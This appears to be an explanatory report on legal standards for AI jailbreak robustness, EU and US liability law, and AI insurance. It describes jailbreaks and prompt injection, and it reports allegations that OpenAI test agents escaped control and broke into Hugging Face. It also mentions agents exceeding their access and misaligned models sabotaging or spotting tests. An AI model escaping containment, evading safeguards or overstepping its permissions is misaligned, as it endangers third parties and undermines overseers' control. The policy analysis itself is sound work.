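The opposing view is that developers should withhold a catastrophic capability until they can show that the safeguards hold. Anthropic itself took this position in the spring. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos and gave only a handful of organisations access, less than three months before it released Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government so that its security agencies could prepare.

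Withholding is a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Officials still need one of the other standards to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Without one, they can keep changing the requirements or single out a company they dislike. (Sacks denied that an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon had anything to do with the Fable order.) Restricted access can also loosen over time. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, which damaged officials' trust.

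The two views are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 companies that run important systems, then to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Withholding Mythos from everyone else gave them time to strengthen defences outside the model.

### The standards applied to one model

Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software that no other public model can find, and write code to exploit them. Common jailbreaks fail against it. After 40 hours, a skilled team finds a jailbreak that gets the model to do this for one widely used hospital product. The developer would need three days to block that jailbreak.

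| Standard | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No known universal jailbreak | Passes | The jailbreak works for only one product |
| Fixed set of attacks | Passes | The set contains only common techniques |
| Work factor of at least 20 expert hours | Passes | The team needed 40 |
| Severity grading | Needs an urgent response | Attackers can't get this help elsewhere |
| Repair until attacks don't pay | Fails | One ransom could repay 40 hours of work within three days |
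| Limited impact | Fails if the public can use it | The exploit code is harmful without any tools |
| Defences outside the model | Passes later | Hospitals have to install the repairs first |
| Withholding | No public release yet | The safeguards have not held |

The model passes the three standards that measure how broad or difficult an attack is, but has trouble meeting those that consider what the attacker gains. The results for "Fix this code" are nearly the opposite. That jailbreak took almost no effort, but on the public evidence it gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models. A government that asks only whether a jailbreak exists would treat the two cases alike. One that asks only how hard the jailbreak was to find would wrongly act against the second model, even though its jailbreak gave attackers less.

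Severity is therefore the best basis for an emergency decision such as the one in June, provided that someone other than the developer grades it. A fixed set of attacks makes a good entry requirement because it takes few resources to run and outsiders can check it. Based on FAR.AI's results, this requirement would have stopped two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested in July. Neither standard is enough for a model that can do damage no other public model can. For such a model, it makes more sense to give defenders access first, then release it more widely once they have repaired the most important systems and independent testers have failed to break the safeguards.

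## What does the law require against malicious third parties?

European and American law mostly requires developers to take reasonable or appropriate precautions against attackers, and neither requires a safeguard that nobody can defeat. A developer may still have to compensate the victim of a successful attack. Under European rules that take effect on 9 December 2026, the maker of a defective product must compensate the victim in full even if a criminal helped cause the harm.

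### Faults and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed design rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary chatbots usually don't count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Under Article 15(4), high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance.

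Although that second duty lacks the words "as possible", the rest of Article 15(5) suggests that it is not a worst-case guarantee. The next sentence requires only technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The paragraph also calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which would be pointless if every attack had to fail.

The duty on faults isn't a guarantee either, but it may demand more effort, because a precaution can be possible and still cost too much to be appropriate. The wording is therefore arguably stricter about accidents than about attacks, although attackers are the better reason for a worst-case standard. Courts haven't decided how much the difference matters, because these duties don't apply yet.

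Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. This figure is normally an average-case estimate, and Article 15 doesn't require a similar figure for resistance to attack.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers a stranger who hides a prompt injection in an email. It fits a jailbreak less well, because the attacker is often a paying customer who is authorised to use the system. But Article 15(5) lists inputs designed to make a model err among the attacks to guard against, so a court could well decide that customers lose their authorisation when they attack the safeguards.

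### A ban that takes account of jailbreaks

The EU has a more explicit rule on getting around safeguards, but it covers only one kind of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

A provider whose system has another purpose breaks the ban only if two conditions hold. The forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. The provider must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct observed or reported misuse.

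According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. One successful jailbreak therefore doesn't prove a violation, but a provider that learns of a jailbreak and doesn't fix it runs a serious risk of being found in violation. The word "reproducible" probably excludes a random failure that occurs once in a million requests, but includes a prompt that works whenever anyone sends it.

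### Late rules and missing standards

The same regulation postponed the duties in Article 15, which were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

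One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on AI cybersecurity from the European standards body CEN, is the standard that should give "appropriate" a testable meaning. The public could comment on it until 14 July 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. The German standards body DIN (2026) says the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves" a goal related to a vulnerability.

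A published standard gives companies legal certainty only after the European Commission reviews it against the AI Act, approves it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first AI Act standard to be listed was EN 18286, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a company manages quality, so it doesn't specify how long a safeguard should hold.

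Some high-risk systems will also be able to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That law requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practice, so a mathematical proof that some failing input exists wouldn't be enough. The rule resembles the "no known universal jailbreak" standard, but companies can less easily avoid looking for vulnerabilities, because they also have to test their products regularly. It isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in this sense.

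### Adversarial testing of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the models from theft and tampering.

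The article sets no minimum level of robustness, so a developer that finds a jailbreak, documents it and reduces the risk can comply even if other jailbreaks remain. But a developer violates the article if it never looks for jailbreaks, even if its model happens to be robust.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The July amendments didn't suspend them, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

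The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaks. They must define in advance which levels of risk they will accept and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Their testers should be able to draw out as much of a model's capability as realistic attackers could, and check whether anyone can bypass the safeguards.

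This is closer to a minimum work factor than to a worst-case guarantee, because it depends on what realistic attackers can do. The code mentions techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, but only as one option. The code's weakness is that each company largely sets its own level of acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's oversight. Signing the code also doesn't establish that a company complies. The European Union notes in the July regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

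### Defective products in Europe

Regulators can punish a company under the AI Act, and injured people can also claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

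A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes a defect unless the maker proves otherwise. Once Article 15 applies, weak protection against attack could expose a maker to claims for damages as well as fines.

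People aren't entitled to expect perfection. Someone who buys a front door can't expect it to stop every burglar, but can expect that a paper clip won't open it. Likewise, a jailbreak that took experts months to find might not reveal a defect, but one that had been on a public forum for months probably would.

A jailbreak discovered a year after a model's release can still make the model defective if the company runs it on its own servers. Courts judge most products as they were when they left the maker's control, and a company that hosts its own model never gives up that control. A maker that still controls a product's software can also be liable for failing to supply the updates needed to keep it safe.

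Under Article 13 of the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The reasoning is that a victim can identify the maker but may never find the hacker. The maker can still try to recover money from the hacker under national law. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the claim.

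Makers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at the relevant time, though member states may remove this defence. It could help a maker whose system was broken by a new kind of attack. It would be hard to use for jailbreaks in general, because AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025.

The directive also leaves out much of the harm people fear from AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company could not claim if an AI agent attacked its servers. According to the preamble, information isn't a product. The directive covers a jailbroken machine that injures someone, but it is much less clear that it covers a jailbroken chatbot that tells a criminal how to injure someone.

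### American negligence and other people's crimes

In the United States, most claims of this kind depend on state law, and negligence is the usual starting point. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

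$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate this, but it shows that negligence is closer to an average-case standard than to a worst-case one. It therefore has the weakness that Brown and Cox found in terrorism models, since $P$ depends on what attackers learn and can't simply be read off past records.

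A criminal's act may relieve a careless defendant of liability for the harm, in which case courts call the act a superseding cause. A foreseeable crime generally doesn't relieve the defendant, especially if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant who was attacked in a hallway, because the landlord had let security lapse while crime in the building rose. The landlord had to take reasonable steps to protect her, but didn't have to guarantee her safety.

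The litigation over the September 2001 attacks extended this reasoning to a manufacturer. In 2003, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have made its cockpit doors harder to break through. The hijackers' crime didn't automatically excuse Boeing, because a company that builds airliners could foresee that someone might try to break into the cockpit. The ruling didn't find Boeing liable; it only let the claims proceed. Similarly, an AI developer whose own testers look for jailbreaks would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen one.

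It is harder to say what a reasonable developer would have done about the jailbreak. Qi and colleagues compare a company that uses no guardrails with one that follows best practice but whose users get around its guardrails. They think an American court could hold the first company liable, with caveats, while the attack might break the causal link between the second company and the harm. They add that a developer can argue the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks. This leaves a jury with little to compare the developer's conduct against.

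That argument, made in 2024, is weaker now because developers have since published results for layered defences, and FAR.AI has turned several common ones into a minimum test. Even in 2024, the lack of an industry custom was not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

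Current lawsuits will test parts of this reasoning. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman is suing OpenAI for negligence and for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), her former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, then sent them to her family and clients. The National Law Review lists another suit on behalf of a victim of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Courts could decide both cases without ruling on how well a safeguard must withstand a jailbreak.

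### California's and New York's frontier AI laws

Neither of the two main state laws on advanced AI sets a required level of robustness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

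A company that promises less in its framework has less to comply with. The law limits this by requiring frameworks to cover certain topics and by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify how long a safeguard must hold. Developers also don't have to report a jailbreak alone to the state. They must report more serious incidents, such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone.

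SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because another company's poorly protected model provides the same information.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that prohibition, which was the closest either state came to a general standard for whether a model is safe enough to release.

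### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) brings claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in during a test, so OpenAI can't argue that an outside criminal broke the chain of causation. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from defending a civil claim by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

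The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, then missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

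Part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. A developer that advertises near-perfect containment may therefore face a stricter test in court than one that describes its limits honestly, even though no statute requires perfect containment.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first point might help OpenAI show that it followed common practice, but the tugboat owners made that argument unsuccessfully. Fixes made after an attack are also weak evidence of whether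 earlier precautions were adequate.

### One overdose, two causes

Suppose a company sells an AI medicine dispenser that takes spoken requests, and the dispenser gives a patient twice the prescribed dose. The patient's hospital bill is 20,000 euros or dollars. In one version, the model misreads an unusual label. In the other, a visitor who wants to hurt the patient uses a jailbreak that has been public for months.

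| Law | The model misreads the label | The visitor uses a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | The dispenser must be as resilient as possible | The dispenser must have appropriate protection |
| EU product liability | The maker pays if the dispenser is defective, even if the maker was careful | The same, and the visitor's crime doesn't reduce the amount |
| US negligence | The patient must prove that the maker was careless | The patient must also show that such an attack was foreseeable |

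In Europe, the patient would probably recover the full €20,000 from the maker in both cases. People are entitled to expect a dispenser to give the right dose and to resist a jailbreak that anyone can find online. If the jailbreak had been new and had taken experts weeks to develop, the maker would have a much better argument that the dispenser wasn't defective.

In the United States, a negligence case over the jailbreak could be easier to win than one over the misread labels. Suppose a fixed dose limit, enforced by software outside the model, would prevent both kinds of overdose and cost the maker $100,000 a year across all its dispensers. If misread labels cause two overdoses a year at $20,000 each, the expected loss is $40,000, and by Hand's formula the maker can reasonably leave the limit out. If the public jailbreak would cause ten more overdoses a year, the expected loss rises to $240,000,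 and leaving the limit out is negligent. A maker that relied on last year's records, from before the jailbreak spread, would have estimated zero attacks.

The patient with the misread label could still sue under American product liability law, which doesn't always require proof of carelessness. The patient whom the visitor attacked might win but not collect the full $20,000 from the maker. In some states, if a jury held the visitor 70 percent responsible, the maker would owe only $6,000, and the patient would have to pursue the visitor for the other $14,000.

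## Can accidental and adversarial AI losses be insured?

Insurers can cover many AI accidents and some deliberate attacks if the losses hit different customers at different times. They have much more trouble covering losses from a flaw in a widely used model that affects thousands of customers at once, whether or not anyone exploits it on purpose.

### What makes a loss insurable

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works best under four conditions:

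1. The insurer can estimate how often losses happen and how much they cost.
2. The losses are largely independent, so one customer's bad year isn't everyone's.
3. The insurer can afford the most it could owe in total.
4. Customers have limited influence over whether a loss happens.

Customers who can influence their losses may take less care once somebody else pays for them, a problem called moral hazard. Customers also know more about their own risks than the insurer does, which can lead to adverse selection, where the riskier customers are more likely to buy insurance. Suppose half of all companies have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million, and the other half have a 1.5 percent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $10,000 a year to cover expected claims. The safer companies expect to lose only $5,000 a year, so many may not buy. If only the riskier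 ones buy at that price, claims average $15,000 and the insurer loses $5,000 per policy.

The four conditions are a shortened version of a list that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, applied the full list to generative AI. It found the worst problems in the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the customer's information advantage over the insurer. There may also be adverse selection, since its survey found that companies that use generative AI heavily or have had serious incidents tend to want insurance more.

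Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, illustrates the problem with using average losses by citing losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But an insurer could price wrong answers and copyright claims separately, so the problem is smaller than this range suggests.

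| Condition | Accidents | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimable rate | Good for common failures in steady use | Past rates mislead once attackers find a new method | Tests are weak evidence if the model recognises them |
| Independence | Good for random errors, poor for a flaw in a shared model | Poor if attackers share a universal jailbreak | Poor if copies respond to the same condition |
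| Affordable maximum | Usually | Yes for most fraud, no for weapons of mass destruction | Not for a highly capable system |
| Limited influence | Customers choose how closely to supervise the system | Customers choose how fast to fix known weaknesses | Developers choose how to train and contain the model |

A loss can be insurable even when an adversary causes it. Home insurers cover burglary because burglars break into only a few of the insured houses each year and the owner normally isn't the burglar. Insurers would stop covering it if one key opened every house and someone posted a copy online.

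### A thousand policies and one flaw

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, give or take 3. It will face more than 21 claims in fewer than one year in a thousand, so $21 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing all 1,000 losses together. The expected loss is still $10 million a year. But on average, the insurer receives no claims in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other year.

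The insurer must have that money available, which makes the policies far more expensive. Suppose investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk. In the independent case, $10 million in premiums covers the expected claims and investors put up another $11 million. Paying them the extra 8 percent adds about $900 to each $10,000 premium. With the shared flaw, they must put up $990 million, which raises the addition to about $79,000. Few customers would pay $89,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

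Most real cases fall between these two. If any two customers' claims have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of claims is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]},$$

where $n$ is the number of policies and $p$ is the chance of a claim on each. With $\rho = 0$ this gives 3.1 claims, and with $\rho = 1$ it gives 99.5. A correlation of just 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a few years of records, more than triples the figure to 10.4.

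Selling more policies helps only if the losses are independent. With 100,000 independent policies, the insurer can expect 1,000 claims, give or take about 31, so the uncertainty falls from roughly 31 percent of expected claims to 3 percent. With the shared flaw, the same growth raises the possible loss from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Spreading customers across models helps. If customers divide equally among five models with independent flaws, the chance of at least one bad event rises to about 5 percent a year, but each event costs $200 million instead of $1 billion. An insurer that wants this protection has to know which model each customer's software relies on, and customers may not know themselves.

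*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this dependence on a few models as the only truly new insurance problem among the 55 AI threats it studied. It found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers. Its claim that a failed model would cause losses for every customer at the same moment is too strong. A hospital may check the model's answers even if a law firm doesn't, and a flaw in reading prescriptions won't affect someone who uses the model to write advertisements.

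### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have faced a similar problem with computer attacks. According to Allen, they began selling narrow cyber policies with low limits in the late 1990s. Over the next two decades they removed digital losses from ordinary liability policies and built a separate market. Large breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 supplied much of the data they needed to set prices. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) cites an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that the market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

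Despite that growth, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) concluded that most damage from malicious cyberattacks remained uninsured and that insurers were still learning how to price it. Past claims also quickly become less useful for pricing. Allen cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A small company with no claims in ten years may have been safe only because attacking it wasn't worth a criminal's time, which would no longer protect it if AI did most of the work.

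The NotPetya attack of 2017 showed that one attacker can cause many losses at once. The malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, entered through Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion required military action. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

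Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers called syndicates sell policies, responded to such disputes with clearer rules. In 2019 it told syndicates to state whether each policy covered cyber losses, starting with property insurance in January 2020. Since March 2023 it has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies must set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible.

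These rules protect insurers from some of the largest correlated losses but leave customers uninsured against them. They also make payment depend on who carried out an attack, which investigators may need months to establish. An AI policy that covered accidents but not sabotage by a misaligned model would raise a similar problem, and evidence about the model's motives could be even harder to interpret.

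Insurers could in principle reduce losses by demanding better security. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, argues that cyber insurers did this by using long questionnaires and charging well-protected customers lower premiums. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which Allen summarises, found nearly the opposite. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed further attacks.

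Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is stronger, because a questionnaire shows what an insurer asked but doesn't show what the customer did or whether losses fell. Allen accepts their account but blames a lack of tools: insurers couldn't see inside customers' systems, didn't pool incident data and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. AI insurers currently lack most of these tools too.

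### Exclusions spread faster than cover

Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026) describes them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products. If the maker of an AI medicine dispenser had that exclusion, its policy probably wouldn't pay for an overdose, whether the model misread a label or a visitor jailbroke it.

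W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 exclusion records in force by August.

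These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. QBE told Claims Journal that it still covers conventional cyber losses when AI is involved. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that Beazley has also added clarifying wording.

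The specialist policies that have appeared cover narrower risks or have fairly low limits:

| Insurer or product | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model performing below an agreed level | The customer and insurer must agree on a measure |
| Armilla | Model errors, made-up answers and some regulatory costs | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including data leaks | Up to $50 million, and the agent must pass an audit |
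| AXA XL's AI addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned training data and some legal claims | Only for companies' own generative models |
| Coalition's deepfake policy | The cost of responding to faked audio or video | A stolen payment may need separate crime cover |

Munich Re's product comes closest to insuring an average-case estimate. The insurer can test a mortgage-screening model on a representative sample of applications, agree on an error rate and pay if the actual rate is higher. This works well for ordinary accidents, but the sample gives little information about what the model would do if fraudsters began designing applications to fool it.

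Counts of what the market covers differ widely because researchers count different policies. Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions, and found that sellers claimed to provide cover in 53 percent of the combinations with a public position. That figure is an upper limit because it relies on sellers' public descriptions, and the contracts may cover less. A Geneva Association table that Allen reproduces lists 90 of 112 combinations as excluded. The table covers eight standard types of corporate insurance, while Leung and colleagues include 14 products designed or extended to cover AI.

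The available cover also doesn't match the incidents people report. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' paper examined 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found no cases of model drift, in which a model gradually gets worse as the world changes, although seven products claim to cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products claim to cover it. Public reports may understate drift, however, because people notice a stolen payment more easily than a slow rise in errors.

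AI developers can't buy enough insurance for their own largest risks either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

### Is an attack on a model a cyberattack?

The same leak of customer data could fall under different policies depending on how it happened. If a criminal steals a password and copies the data, a cyber policy will normally cover the loss. If a prompt injection makes an agent send the data out, the insurer may dispute whether the attacker had "unauthorised access", because nobody stole a password. An AI policy might treat the same event as a model error.

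Leung and colleagues suggest that coverage for attacks on models could gradually move from cyber policies to AI policies, but they think cyber insurance is more likely to remain the main cover. Cyber insurers have absorbed new kinds of attack before, including ransomware. Most attacks on models also end in a familiar loss, such as stolen data, even if they begin with an unusual input.

Losses without an attacker are harder to classify under insurance policies. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent instead exploits one of the flaws and exposes sensitive data. There is no hacker, and the agent had permission to access the network. Some policies also depend on what a "user" did, and the agent's actions may not count if "user" means an employee or contractor. Insurers may therefore cover the break-in at Hugging Face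 more readily than the same behaviour by a company's own agent.

Many policies don't mention AI at all, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by AIUC, put more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap. But the head of the broker Marsh also sees uncertainty, while reporting very few claims so far, and says the industry needs to understand how AI risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

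Insurers can sometimes require a safer design instead of estimating how often attacks will succeed. An agent is especially exposed to prompt injection if it can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. Leung and colleagues recommend that insurers treat this combination as a reason to require changes before selling cover. If the customer removes one of the three abilities, the insurer no longer has to guess how many attackers will try to exploit the combination.

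### Should governments cover the largest losses?

When private insurers wouldn't cover a nuclear catastrophe, the US government stepped in with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, ordinary insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion. Reactor operators pay their shares of that $13 billion only after an accident, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. The law caps the industry's liability, so any further losses would fall on the government, or on the victims if Congress didn't act.

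Britain created Pool Re, a shared pool for terrorism insurance, in 1993 after bombings in London drove insurers out of the market. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack and losses are large enough, each insurer pays a deductible and the federal government pays 80 percent of the rest, up to an overall cap of $100 billion. Congress meant the programme to be temporary but has renewed it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. The Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* puts take-up of terrorism insurance at about two-thirds.

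*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the nuclear example to propose making AI developers exclusively liable for certain catastrophes, without any need to prove carelessness. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it, which would give insurers a reason to study the dangers and demand precautions. Cyber insurance customers, by contrast, could choose a less demanding insurer or go without. Mandatory insurance would rule out going without, but it doesn't by itself prevent insurers from competing for customers by asking fewer questions.

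Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge developers fees and act as insurer of last resort for losses beyond what private insurers can cover. The fees would go back to the industry to fund research that reduces the risks, under a formula that favors projects with many contributors.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an AI version of the three nuclear layers, in which the government could demand security measures in return for its promise. Allen supports the idea but notes that the comparison is imperfect. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas thousands of companies may use one AI model in ways that nobody has listed. That would make it much harder to decide which AI losses came from the same event. After the Merck case, Allen wants the law to define in advance what counts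 as a catastrophic model failure, how large the losses must be and who certifies them.

The main objection is that public money can weaken the incentive to be careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support could leave the public covering losses while companies keep the profits, and could encourage countries to compete by loosening their AI rules.

Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard saves $10 million a year in expected losses, so a developer that pays for all the harm should buy it. If the government pays everything above $300 million, the developer saves only $3 million a year and has no financial reason to buy it.

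A fee based on risk can restore the incentive to buy the safeguard. The government's expected cost is $14 million without the safeguard and $7 million with it. If the fee equals that cost, the safeguard saves the developer $7 million in fees and $3 million in its own losses, so it is again worth buying. A flat fee or a free guarantee wouldn't restore the incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar criticism of the terrorism programme, calling it a subsidy that has created moral hazard. To set a fee based on risk, however, the government has to verify that the safeguard works, and it will usually know less than the developer.

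A developer's incentive may be weak even without a public guarantee. If its assets are worth $300 million, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard again saves it only $3 million. The government may also have to help victims even if it never promised to. A guarantee with fees and safety requirements could therefore strengthen incentives, while one without them would weaken incentives for any developer that could have paid the damages itself.

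It is less clear that governments need to act soon. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risk. Their argument is plausible for ordinary AI accidents but less convincing for a failure in a model that many customers share, because the largest possible loss grows with the number of customers using it.

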